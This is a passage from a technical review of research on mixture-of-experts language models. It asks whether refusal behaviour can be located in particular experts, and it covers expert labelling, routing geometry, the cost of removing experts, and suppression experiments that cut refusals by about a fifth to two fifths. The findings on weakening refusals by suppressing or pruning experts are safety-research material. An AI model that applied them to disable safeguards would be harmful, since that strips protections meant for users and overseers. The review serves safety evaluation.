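An expert can mix concepts even if it consists of a single neuron. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small MoEs with about 80 million parameters, in which each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes one direction back. They call these experts monosemantic by construction, but when they inspected the ten words that each of the 8,192 experts promoted most, only about 15% of the experts had words clearly from one category, and 65% were moderately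 polysemantic.

None of the 58 concepts in the study by Herbst and colleagues concerns safety. A reader can usually recognise a digit or a determiner from the token and its neighbours, whereas harmfulness can depend on the whole request. The probes for harmful content in *SAFEx* used an expert's entire output, so they can't show whether the information is in one neuron or many. Running k-sparse probes on matched harmful and benign requests would show which.

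### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues also labelled entire experts automatically. They ran 2 million tokens from The Pile through each model in snippets of 32 tokens. To find where an expert mattered most, they multiplied its routing weight by the length of its output vector, g(x)‖E(x)‖, so that selected experts with near-zero output would score low. They kept the 40 highest-scoring snippets for each expert. A language model read 20 of them, along with the next tokens that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model then judged which of 20 new snippets fitted the description. Ten came from the same expert's top 40 and ten from other experts in the layer.

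The team labelled about a thousand experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and many in Qwen3 exceeded 0.9. The labels tend to describe small tasks rather than whole subjects. For example, one expert completes terms from role-playing games, and another responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts.

These scores cover only a small part of what an expert does. Both the description and the test used the 40 strongest snippets, but an average expert in OLMoE processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens. A good label can also describe more than one job. One label combines algebraic variables with Japanese honorifics, and another combines hobbies and crafts with biological terms. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, and they recommend treating the labels as tentative.

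One of their failures shows how a safety label could go wrong. The language model labeled an expert as handling philosophical, legal or logical propositions, apparently because some snippets mentioned Murphy's law and Socrates. The expert responded to explanations and causal reasoning on any subject, so the second model rejected most of its everyday examples and the label scored 0.30. If the snippets had come from refusals, the language model might have labeled the same expert as one that explains why a request is dangerous.

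A few of the labels mention crime, weapons or morality. But The Pile dates from 2020, before chat assistants became common, so it contains hardly any refusals. Researchers would have to run the procedure on conversations to find refusal experts this way.

To test whether the labels predict an expert's effect, the researchers used pairs of trigger and target words. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert that completes idioms should run on the second "the" and promote "room". They chose ten experts from each of three OLMoE layers and tested each expert on 20 cases generated from its label alone. For each case, they calculated how much every expert in the layer directly raised the score of the target word. In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or at least in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped it 80% of the time.

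The first-place results are the most informative. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, so almost any selected expert that doesn't lower the target's score will be in the top eight. The 80% is also unremarkable, since an expert would be idle on 87.5% of tokens if routing were even. The test shows that a label can predict when an expert runs, which routing counts alone can't do. But the team measured the expert's contribution without removing it, so another expert might have supplied the same word if it had been removed.

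### What sends a token to an expert

Lasy and colleagues asked which properties of a token predict that the router will choose a given expert. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each expert, they selected the 20 features that best predicted its use. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups.

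If an expert handled one subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group. If the features were random, they would fall into about 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) = 16.6 groups, assuming the 50 groups are equal in size. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE. Their features are therefore more coherent than a random set, but closer to random than to a single subject.

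Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that unrelated features rarely occur together and so interfere little, which means an expert can handle poetry and tax law more easily than two branches of tax law. The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues couldn't show a preference for combining unrelated features, because their features were all independent and no two were more closely related than any others.

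The other explanation is load balancing. Developers often add a penalty during training that makes the router spread tokens evenly over the experts. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to send each subject to many experts. OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens, enough for many subjects, so this argument seems weaker there unless the penalty applied to smaller portions of each batch. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues in which balancing within small portions removed the differences in expert use between topics.

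The group count may overstate how many functions an expert has. For example, opening brackets in LaTeX, Python and chess annotations could belong to three groups, even though an expert that closes brackets does the same thing for all of them. The result also doesn't show whether experts are more coherent in models with sparser routing, such as Qwen3, because both models select 12.5% of their experts.

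Lasy and colleagues also combined the features into a written explanation of each expert and tested how well a language model could use it to predict when the expert is used. The average score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. On gpt-oss-20b, explanations based on which tokens the expert receives averaged 0.30. Most labels from Herbst and colleagues scored higher than the combined explanations. The tests differ, but one likely reason is that an expert is easier to describe where its output is strongest than across all the tokens it receives.

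These results mean that even a correct safety label for an expert, such as "responds to requests about weapons", could describe only one of the expert's ten or so groups of features. A researcher who compares harmful and benign prompts would find that group and miss the others.

### What the router can read

A router is linear, so its scores are Rh, where h is the hidden state and R is a matrix with one row per expert. R has far fewer rows than h has entries, so many changes to h leave all the scores the same. Ye and colleagues therefore split h into a router-visible part, which determines the scores, and a router-blind part, which has no effect on them.

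The visible part is the projection of h onto the row space of R, which contains every combination of its rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives R = UΣVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the row space. Then

h_vis = VVᵀh and h_blind = h − VVᵀh.

Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and so

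R h_blind = UΣVᵀh − UΣVᵀVVᵀh = UΣVᵀh − UΣVᵀh = 0.

For example, suppose h has three numbers and two experts have router weights (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). If h = (2, 1, 5), the scores are 3 and 1. The visible part is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Replacing the 5 with 500 would change neither score, but the selected expert would still receive the 500 as input.

In real models the blind part is much larger than the visible one. The router can read at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and at most 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. A model could therefore represent harmfulness in the blind part of a layer, where the selected experts would respond to it but the router would not. Harmful and benign prompts would then use the same experts in that layer but get different outputs from them. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also note that similar hidden states must produce similar router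 scores, but that different hidden states can produce similar scores too.

The blind part can still influence routing in later layers. Ye and colleagues trained probes on six models to predict which expert would receive the highest weight. Probes on the visible part predicted the current layer's choice with about 99% accuracy, but the next layer's with only about 35%. Probes on the blind part predicted the next layer's choice with 65–75% accuracy. They conclude that experts turn information the current router can't use into information the next one can. Probes on the blind part also predicted the current layer's choice about 67% of the time, even though the blind part can't affect that choice, so a probe can succeed without a causal connection.

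### Paths across layers

Each router uses very little of the hidden state, so Ye and colleagues reasoned that a single choice of expert groups tokens only coarsely and that several choices in a row might group them precisely. They define a token's path as the sequence of its highest-weighted experts. They recorded paths through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text.

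Tokens with the same path often had related meanings, even in different languages. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words for it, and another grouped cholesterol, sugar and the Spanish word for fat. The same token could also take different paths. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the colon took visibly different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day.

A path is expected to be more specific than an expert, because tokens that share a path go to the same expert at every layer. With 32 experts per layer, there are 32⁹ possible paths through nine layers, or about 35 trillion. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths in ordinary MoEs too, but some concentration is unavoidable when there are far more paths than tokens.

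A better test is what the tokens in a group have in common. The researchers sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using either the visible part, the blind part or the full hidden state, and then grouped tokens that shared the same clusters through all nine layers. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, so interpretability alone doesn't favour the visible part. But in samples of ten tokens per group, the visible part gave 4.3 different tokens on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind part and 1.4 for the full state, where most groups were repetitions of one token. The visible part's groups therefore reflected shared meaning or function more than identical wording.

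Ye and colleagues didn't test any safety concept, and they didn't change the model's routing to see whether its behaviour changed. If their account also holds for refusals, "safety path" would be a better term than "safety expert", and each expert on that path would belong to many other paths. Their method follows only one of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b selects in each layer, so the other three could contribute to a refusal without appearing in the path.

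### Experts used for nearly every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, looked for routed experts that a model uses whatever the subject. They called these experts a Standing Committee. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine areas. In each layer, they

1. averaged each expert's routing weight over the questions in each area;
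2. ranked the experts within each area;
3. kept those in the top k in more than 80% of areas (at least eight of the nine), where k is the number of experts the model selects per token; and
4. dropped any expert that did no better than another candidate on both average rank and consistency of rank, and worse on at least one.

The last step keeps the committees small. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts were the top six in all nine areas, but the committee included only four of them.

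Committees had one to five members and took between 14% and 70.5% of a layer's routing weight. The researchers describe this as the majority of the weight, but their layer-by-layer results show that committees took more than half in only 15 of 90 layers: ten of 26 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none of 16 in OLMoE. Even so, the weight was highly concentrated. In one Qwen3 layer, a single expert took 14%, compared with 0.8% under even routing. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two always-active experts meant to hold common knowledge, yet some of its routed experts still served every subject.

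Some of this overlap may come from the format of the questions. The researchers usually recorded routing only at the last token, and multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also suggest that committees may reflect syntax common to the benchmark's questions. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages, they again found small committees in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only 8 of the 28 members across the 14 layers they report also belonged to the MMLU committee for the same layer. The experts that count as general-purpose therefore depend partly on the text used.

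The team also suppressed the committee in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 3% to at least 33%. The team didn't suppress other frequently used experts for comparison, so the damage may not be specific to committee members. Such damage can also make refusal experiments misleading, because a model may stop refusing only because it can no longer produce a coherent answer.

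### Mixed inputs and narrow outputs

Many of these findings are compatible, because an expert can receive all kinds of tokens and still do one thing with them. Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and compared each expert with the average of its layer, separately for the tokens it received and the tokens it promoted. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergences for three experts from OLMoE.

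| What the expert does | Divergence of tokens received | Divergence of tokens promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Closes LaTeX brackets | 0.065 | 0.349 |
| Completes role-playing-game terms | 0.102 | 0.417 |
| Responds to fragments of Asian and African names | 0.176 | 0.130 |

The expert for role-playing games mostly receives common words such as "and" or "of", but it promotes terms such as "damage" and "dungeon". It would look like a generalist to someone who examined only its incoming tokens, even though its output is specialized. A committee member could likewise have one narrow function that is used in every subject. In OLMoE and Qwen3, words such as "what", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee members.

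This resolves only part of the disagreement. Lasy and colleagues' features come from hidden states, which include context, so their variety reflects more than a mixture of common words. Some experts probably do perform unrelated functions. Like Lasy and colleagues, Herbst and colleagues studied layer 15 of OLMoE, so one could check whether the experts with the best labels also have the fewest groups of features. If they don't, the labels probably miss much of what the experts do.

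The input and output sides also correspond to the two tasks behind a refusal. An expert that detects harm might resemble the one for names, with distinctive input and varied output. An expert that produces refusals might resemble the one that closes brackets, with ordinary input and a strong tendency to promote words like "sorry" and "cannot". Routing counts on prompts are better suited to finding experts that detect harm and could easily miss those that produce refusals, especially since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a model's routing while it reads a prompt doesn't predict its routing while it writes the reply.

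## The argument from shared use: why changing one expert affects other abilities

Most experts handle both harmful and benign prompts, so an edit meant to affect refusals also changes how the model processes ordinary text. The model may lose some abilities as a result, depending partly on how well its other experts can compensate.

### Removing an expert and scaling it down

Song and Zheng worked out exactly how a layer's output changes when someone removes one expert, in *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026), which presents a method for shrinking MoE models. The weights of the selected experts add up to one, so without expert i the others have a total weight of 1 − gᵢ. Renormalising means dividing by this total so that the weights add up to one again. The new output is

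y′ = (y − gᵢEᵢ) / (1 − gᵢ),

and subtracting the old output gives

y′ − y = −[gᵢ / (1 − gᵢ)] (Eᵢ − y).

How much removing an expert changes a layer's output depends on the expert's weight and on how far its output is from the layer's combined output. Song and Zheng give an example with three equally weighted experts whose outputs are single numbers. If the outputs are 8, 3 and 10, their average is 7, and removing the 8 shifts it by 0.5. If the outputs are 8, 3 and −10, removing the 8 shifts the average by 3.8.

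When an expert is removed, the router usually selects the next expert in its ranking instead. In the earlier Mixtral example, the output was 0.73E₂ + 0.27E₅. Removing the fifth expert would bring in the fourth, which had the next-highest score, and the output would become 0.77E₂ + 0.23E₄. If the fourth and fifth experts produce similar outputs for this token, the combined output changes little.

Scaling an expert down works differently. Multiplying its output by a factor s between 0 and 1, with the weights left alone, changes the layer's output by

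−(1 − s) gᵢEᵢ.

Scaling down an expert's output doesn't bring in another expert to replace it, and the layer's output changes even if the experts agree. If E₂ and E₅ were identical, removing E₅ and renormalising would change nothing, but halving E₅'s output would shrink the layer's output by about 13%. Scaling does let a developer choose the size of the change. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, scaled down experts that handled hazardous text because setting them to zero would have severely damaged general capability. But the factor s is the same for harmful and benign tokens, so scaling weakens both uses of the expert.

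Renormalising can itself do damage. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were trained with routing weights that add up to less than one. Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, removed between a quarter and three quarters of these models' experts and found that accuracy was 0.8 to 8.5 points lower when they renormalised the remaining weights than when they kept the original scale. Researchers who renormalise such a model in a suppression experiment could therefore mistake damage caused by the new scale for an effect of the missing expert.

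Removing an always-active expert subtracts its whole contribution from every token, and the router doesn't fill the gap.

### How much ordinary text an edit reaches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the router selects an expert for 40% of the tokens in harmful prompts and 25% of those in benign ones. This 15-point routing gap would put the expert high on most lists of safety-relevant experts, but removing it would also affect a quarter of the tokens in benign prompts.

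The gap gives harmful and benign prompts equal weight, but harmful prompts are rare in normal use. If one token in 1,000 comes from a harmful prompt, the harmful share of the expert's traffic is

(0.001 × 0.40) / (0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0016,

or 0.16%. The expert processes about 620 benign tokens for every harmful one. Even if it ran on only 1% of benign tokens, a gap of 39 points, about 96% of its traffic would be benign.

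Removing several experts affects more tokens than removing one. If five such experts are in different layers and the router selects them independently, about 76% of benign tokens (1 − 0.75⁵) use at least one of them. The share could be as low as 25% if all five serve the same tokens, and it could approach 100% if they serve different ones. Removing many less frequently selected experts can also affect a large share of tokens. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on 6.25% of tokens, so under the same assumption, about 54% of tokens would use at least one of 12 such experts in different layers. The *SAFEx* control group also has 12 experts.

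These figures count only the tokens that use a removed expert directly. Attention then carries the changed hidden states to later tokens, and routers in later layers may respond by choosing different experts. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, measured this shift in Qwen3-30B-A3B after teaching it 1,000 altered facts. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer changed most expert selections in later layers. In layers 11 to 20, roughly three of the eight experts selected per layer stayed the same, even on prompts unrelated to the edited facts (experts selected both before and after the edit made up 25% of those selected at either time). The model's score on unrelated facts fell from 84 to 41.

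### Separate neurons, overlapping neurons and a common function

Editing only part of an expert might avoid some of this damage, depending on how the expert combines its safety function with its other functions.

Targeted edits are easiest when an expert uses separate neurons for safety and its other abilities, because a developer could then change or protect only the safety neurons. Meng and colleagues protect such neurons in always-active experts. They compare each neuron's activity on about 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts, then freeze the neurons with an unusually large difference during training, typically 1–3% of the total. Like the routing gap, though, this difference may reflect the prompts' subject instead of their intent. Neuron-level edits also seem to disturb routing less. *TENP* (2026) reports that removing whole experts from a DeepSeek model strongly changed how often the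 router selected the remaining ones, especially in deep layers, while removing neurons inside experts left the selection frequencies almost unchanged.

If both functions use the same neurons, switching any of them off affects both. But the functions may use the neurons in different combinations, in which case an edit to the expert's output matrix can change one function without changing the other. Suppose two neurons have the values (2, 1) on hazardous text and (1, 1) on benign text. An edit that adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the first value minus the second, would change the output on hazardous text, where the difference is 1, but not on benign text, where it is 0.

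Gu and colleagues apply this idea to all of an expert's neurons. They collect the lists of neuron values, k, that the expert produces on prompts whose answers should stay the same. They then build a matrix P that removes every direction these lists use, so that Pk = 0. They restrict the change in the output matrix to the form ΔP, so the expert's output on those prompts changes by ΔPk, which is also zero. In layers 11 to 20 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the experts selected for unrelated prompts before and after editing overlapped by 87%, and the score on unrelated facts fell only from 84 to 81. The projection P explains only part of the stable routing, because the overlap was still 74% without it, compared with 25% for ordinary fine-tuning.

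This method needs directions that the preserved prompts don't use, and a varied sample of ordinary text may leave few of them. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that fine-tuning on useful data and on harmful data changed models' weights in overlapping directions, and concluded that linear methods can't cleanly isolate safety in the weights. However, that study compared the effects of whole training runs, so a narrow edit inside one expert might still succeed.

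If both purposes need the same function, no edit inside the expert can change one without affecting the other. For example, recognising the name of a dangerous chemical helps a model both refuse a request to make it and teach chemistry. If the expert produces the same neuron values k in both situations, any change Δ to its output matrix alters both outputs by the same amount, Δk. Removing neurons, scaling the expert or retraining it would also affect both uses. The developer would have to make the change elsewhere, such as in a later component that turns recognition into a refusal and is not used to teach chemistry.

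When Jin and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from three models, MMLU scores fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points. Ten biology and health subjects contain 15% of the benchmark's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the drop. A shared function would produce this pattern, since virology students and weapon makers need much of the same knowledge. The pattern would also appear if the edit was imprecise and damaged neighbouring knowledge that the models store separately.

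### Unequal importance and compensation

The number of tokens an edit reaches, calculated above, is a poor guide to how much damage it does. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example. Removing three of the 6,144 layer–expert pairs in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its average score on nine benchmarks from 70.2 to 55.0, while removing randomly chosen experts left it at 70.4. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of more than 15,000 experts lowered the average on a set of harder tests from 75.6 to 1.8.

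Su and colleagues identified these "super experts" by their extremely large outputs, not by how often they run. The outputs create huge values in the hidden state. The model needs these values for attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the attention regardless of their meaning. A super expert on a list of supposed safety experts would therefore mislead researchers in the same way as a member of the Standing Committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues described, because suppressing it might stop refusals simply by breaking the model.

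Other experts also differ in importance. According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic, 27% of the total, reduced a model's accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-contributing expert reduced it by about as much.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics can predict such differences. At each of 200 token positions, they removed the selected expert ranked highest on a statistic such as selection frequency, then separately removed the lowest-ranked one, and compared the increases in loss. They tried four statistics in five layers of each of three models. Removing the higher-ranked expert did not reliably increase loss more in any of the 60 combinations.

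This test compares experts on a single token. Over a whole text, an expert that runs more often has more chances to affect the output, so frequency could still help predict total damage. That may be why *FN-Prune* (2026), drawing on earlier work, describes frequency as a good enough guide when developers remove a moderate share of experts.

Other experts can also compensate for a missing one. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight selected experts at one position in OLMoE. In the early and middle layers they tested, the loss rose by less than 0.083 on average, which corresponds to a drop of roughly 8% in the probability of the actual next token. In the last layer, it rose by 0.431, a drop of 35%. An edit that reaches a quarter of benign tokens may therefore do little harm in one layer and much more in another. But they changed only one position in one layer at a time. A permanent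 edit affects every token that would have used the expert, so less of the computation is left intact to compensate.

The effects of removing several experts don't add up, because their contributions can reinforce or cancel each other. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) criticises standard methods because they score each expert separately. Song and Zheng's results show how hard it is to predict the combined effect. When they refined their formula to account for renormalisation, one pruned model ended up closer to its original, but another ended up further away.

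A change in the model's internal predictions may also not affect the text it writes. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) made Qwen3-30B-A3B use experts associated with money in 16 middle layers. The model's predictions made words about money 3.6 times as likely as when it was forced to use random experts, but these words made up only about 1% of the generated text, no more than with the random experts. Formatting was much easier to change. When they sent a colon in Python code through experts used for clock times and kept using those experts as the model wrote, digits rose from 9% to 79% of the output. Stopping after the first four generated tokens still raised the share to 60%, probably because each digit made another one more likely. An edit that affects only a few tokens could therefore change a whole reply.

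### Measuring what the model lost

Neither traffic nor the size of the output change determines how much ability a model loses after an edit, so researchers have to measure the loss, and the result can depend on the test they choose. Ali and colleagues replaced each of a quarter of the experts with its average output. The models kept 92–97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but only 5–65% of their scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and at most 17% of their coding scores. The text used to choose the experts also matters. When Ali and colleagues chose them using mathematical text, OLMoE kept 97% of its GSM8K score after losing half its experts.

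Averages can also hide losses. After Song and Zheng's method removed a quarter of its experts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 62.1 on nine benchmarks, slightly above the original's 61.6, but its score on a test of graduate-level knowledge fell from 62.8 to 57.8. With half the experts removed, 25.8% of its answers to coding problems reached the length limit, up from 16.0%.

A safety edit usually changes far fewer experts, but a multiple-choice average could miss its side effects in the same way. A better evaluation would include written answers and harmless questions on subjects close to the hazardous one. It would also compare the edit with the removal of other experts that run equally often on benign text, since removing random experts often does too little damage to make a useful comparison. Song and Zheng warn that, conversely, removing experts to save memory can alter a model's safety-related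 responses even when its task scores remain stable.

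## Evidence from intervention: does refusal depend on the experts that were identified?

To find out whether refusals depend on a set of experts, researchers suppress the set and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. If refusals drop, at least one of the experts contributes to them, perhaps only by supplying something that a later component needs. The drop doesn't show that any of these experts specialises in safety, because a model also needs general-purpose experts to write a refusal. The experts may contribute even if refusals don't drop, since the router selects other experts in their place, and those may do the same job.

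In the two studies with the clearest figures, suppressing the identified experts removed between a quarter and two fifths of refusals. Neither study had the controls to show that suppressing other experts would have had a smaller effect.

### What a drop in refusals has to be compared with

To interpret a drop in refusals, researchers need to know how far refusals fall when they suppress other experts. The comparison experts should be in the same layers and run about as often on the same prompts. Choosing them at random isn't enough, as an experiment by Ternovtsii and Bilak illustrates. In one of their small MoEs, suppressing an expert for words about time lowered the probability of such words by 34%, while random suppression had no measurable effect. But a random expert in these models hardly ever runs on a given prompt, and suppressing an expert that isn't running can't change the output.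 Suppressing two of the experts they targeted also had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts.

Researchers draw, say, 99 random sets from a pool of experts that are used equally often, suppress each set in turn, and rank the identified set against them by how much suppression reduces refusals. If the identified set were not special, it would have a 1% chance of ranking first.

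This control matters because removing experts without regard to safety can also weaken refusals. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine MoE models running about two thirds of their usual number of experts per token, a common way to make such models faster. The test used 472 harmful requests with an added instruction not to refuse. Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful answers to 65.0% of the requests, up from 46.6%. The share rose by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points in all three. The other six models showed no significant rise, and one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, became safer.

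Researchers also need to check what the model writes when it doesn't refuse. Marbut and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, answers, and a third group that included incoherent or off-topic text. The unmodified Mixtral refused 80% of harmful requests and answered 20%. After one of their interventions, it refused only 48% but answered 18%, and about a third of the replies fell into the third group. Counting only refusals would have suggested a large loss of safety, although harmful answers had not become more common.

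Results also vary from run to run, even if a model always picks the most probable token, because calculations that process many requests together are not exactly reproducible. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran seven unmodified models four times each, the share of harmful answers shifted by up to 2.75 percentage points. Labelling adds further uncertainty. The rise in Qwen1.5-MoE was 18.4 points by the automatic classifier, but 13.6 points by the labels of two people who didn't know which version of the model had produced each reply.

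### Four models in *SAFEx*

*SAFEx* suppressed its control group, the experts that models use heavily on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. The table shows the share of plain harmful requests that each model refused before and after suppression. The last column gives the unmodified model's refusal rate on jailbreaks.

| Model | Experts suppressed | Refused before | Refused after | Refusals that remained | Jailbreaks refused |
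|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 76% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 74% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 76% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 72% | 47.0% |

The refusal rate fell by about 20 points in every model. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 prompts. With that many, the standard error of the drop in Qwen3 would be about 2.3 points, so sampling error can't explain a drop of this size. The paper concludes that safety depends disproportionately on a few experts.

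The 12 experts targeted in Qwen3 are only 0.2% of its 6,144 experts, but they can make up a larger share of the experts selected for each token because the method picks experts that run often. Qwen3 makes 384 selections per token, so the 12 would account for 3% of them if they all ran on every token. The upper limit is also 3% in DeepSeekMoE and Mixtral, and 5% in Qwen1.5-MoE. These are still small fractions, and about three quarters of refusals survived in each model. Other routed experts, always-active experts or attention must be able to produce those refusals, but the experiment doesn't show which of them do.

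*SAFEx* reports no test of suppressing random experts. The nearest thing to a control is a second experiment on Qwen3, in which the researchers chose the experts without repeated sampling. Suppressing the resulting set of 15 experts lowered refusals from 93.6% to 86.6%. Although this set was larger and its experts were frequently used, suppressing it had only about a third of the effect of suppressing the first 12, so those 12 do seem to matter more than most. But one comparison set can't show how much the effect varies between sets, and the two sets may overlap.

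The results from *SafeStart* strengthen the evidence that refusal depends on the identified experts in Qwen3, but weaken it for Qwen1.5-MoE. Qwen3 didn't become less safe when it ran fewer experts, so its refusals don't seem to collapse whenever the model is disturbed. In Qwen1.5-MoE, untargeted removal had an effect almost as large as the 22.4-point effect of targeted removal in *SAFEx*. The two studies used different prompts and measures, so this is only a rough comparison.

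The experiment also didn't measure capability, so in some of the lost refusals the model could have produced broken text instead of refusing. This could happen, for example, if the 12 experts included one of the super experts that Su and colleagues found in Qwen3.

The table can also be used to test the theory behind the control group. If jailbreaks worked only by keeping these experts out of use, suppressing the experts should lower refusals as much as a jailbreak does. In Qwen3, suppression lowered refusals by 22.0 points and jailbreaks lowered them by 48.4, so suppression had 45% of the jailbreaks' effect. The share was 63% in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE and 82% in Mixtral. More than half of the jailbreaks' effect in Qwen3 must therefore come from something else, such as a failure to detect that the request is harmful.

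### One hundred harmful prompts in Mixtral

Siddiky suppressed two sets of five layer–expert pairs in Mixtral, one chosen by selection frequency and one by router gradient. For each of 100 harmful prompts, Siddiky compared a reply from the unmodified model with one from the suppressed model. A reply counted as restricted if it was a refusal or otherwise gave no meaningful help. Incoherent replies therefore count as restricted, so they can't explain a drop in the number of restricted replies.

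| | Frequency-based set | Gradient-based set |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted without suppression | 24 | 34 |
| Restricted with suppression | 14 | 22 |
| Changed from restricted to unrestricted | 18 | 15 |
| Changed from unrestricted to restricted | 8 | 3 |
| Restricted both times | 6 | 19 |
| Unrestricted both times | 68 | 63 |

The two counts without suppression come from separate runs of the same model, and they differ by 10. That difference is as large as the effect of the frequency-based set and nearly as large as the effect of the gradient-based set. Siddiky therefore advises caution in comparing the two experiments.

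The paired changes allow a better test. If suppression did nothing, a prompt whose label changed would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. In the first experiment 26 labels changed, 8 of them toward restriction. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

p = 2 · Σ C(26, i) / 2²⁶, summed over i = 0, …, 8,

where C(26, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of 26. This gives 2 × 2,533,987 / 67,108,864, or about 0.08. For the gradient-based set, with 3 of 18 changes toward restriction, it is 2 × 988 / 262,144, or about 0.008.

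The evidence for the frequency-based set is therefore weak, and the evidence for the gradient-based set is fairly strong, even after allowing for two tests. This doesn't show that the gradient finds better experts, because chance could easily explain the difference between the two results with so few prompts. Of the labels that changed, 69% moved away from restriction in one experiment and 83% in the other. The test also depends on the labelling being equally strict for both replies, and Siddiky doesn't mention hiding from the labeller which reply came from the suppressed model.

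Both sets consisted of pairs used more often on benign prompts than on harmful ones. Suppressing them still weakened refusals, perhaps because refusals depend on these experts even though harmful prompts are routed to them less often. If so, the sign of the routing gap is a poor guide to what an expert does. Alternatively, the particular experts may hardly matter, because suppressing any five pairs in different layers of Mixtral would affect roughly three quarters of tokens. In *SAFEx*, suppressing two Mixtral experts chosen for heavy use on harmful requests also weakened refusals. If sets chosen by such different rules have similar effects, random sets might too. Siddiky didn't suppress random pairs, or pairs used more often on harmful prompts, either of which would help settle the question.

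### Where the refusal signal is

Marbut and colleagues instead asked which parts of the model carry the signal that steers it toward refusing. They worked with refusal directions, patterns in the hidden state that control whether a model refuses. A direction taken from a whole layer's output mixes the contributions of the experts, attention and all earlier layers. They compared its effect on refusals with that of directions taken from individual experts' outputs. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, each with three system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message).

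Marbut and colleagues searched across layers among experts with large routing gaps and found that the direction from a single expert had, on average, 78% of the full direction's effect. At the layer and token position where the full direction worked best, a single expert reached 54%, and the layer's selected experts together reached 61%. They attribute the remainder to signal that bypasses the experts, carried by attention or by earlier layers.

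Each percentage compares one expert's direction with the full effect, so the percentages aren't shares of a total. In one setting a single expert's direction had 112% of the full effect, and several experts could each reach 78% if they carried the same information. The effects also don't add up. Combining directions from two experts in gpt-oss-20b almost eliminated the effect. The researchers derived the directions from the outputs of every expert on every token, including tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere. The directions therefore reflect the information about a harmful request that is available in an expert's output, which may be more than the expert contributes in normal use.

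The experts' share of the effect depended on the system prompt. Without one, the methods restricted to the best layer averaged 76% of the full effect. A short instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced this to 54%, and a longer set of safety guidelines reduced it to 43%. The decline came from gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, where a single expert accounted for only 16% and 1% of the effect, respectively, under the longer prompt. OLMoE showed no clear decline, but its safety training seems weak, since it answered about half of the harmful requests before any intervention. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts hold the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention carries the instructions in the prompt. They haven't tested this by isolating attention. If they are right, an audit of experts alone would miss much of what makes a deployed model refuse, because deployed models usually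 have system prompts.

### Routing gaps as a guide to location

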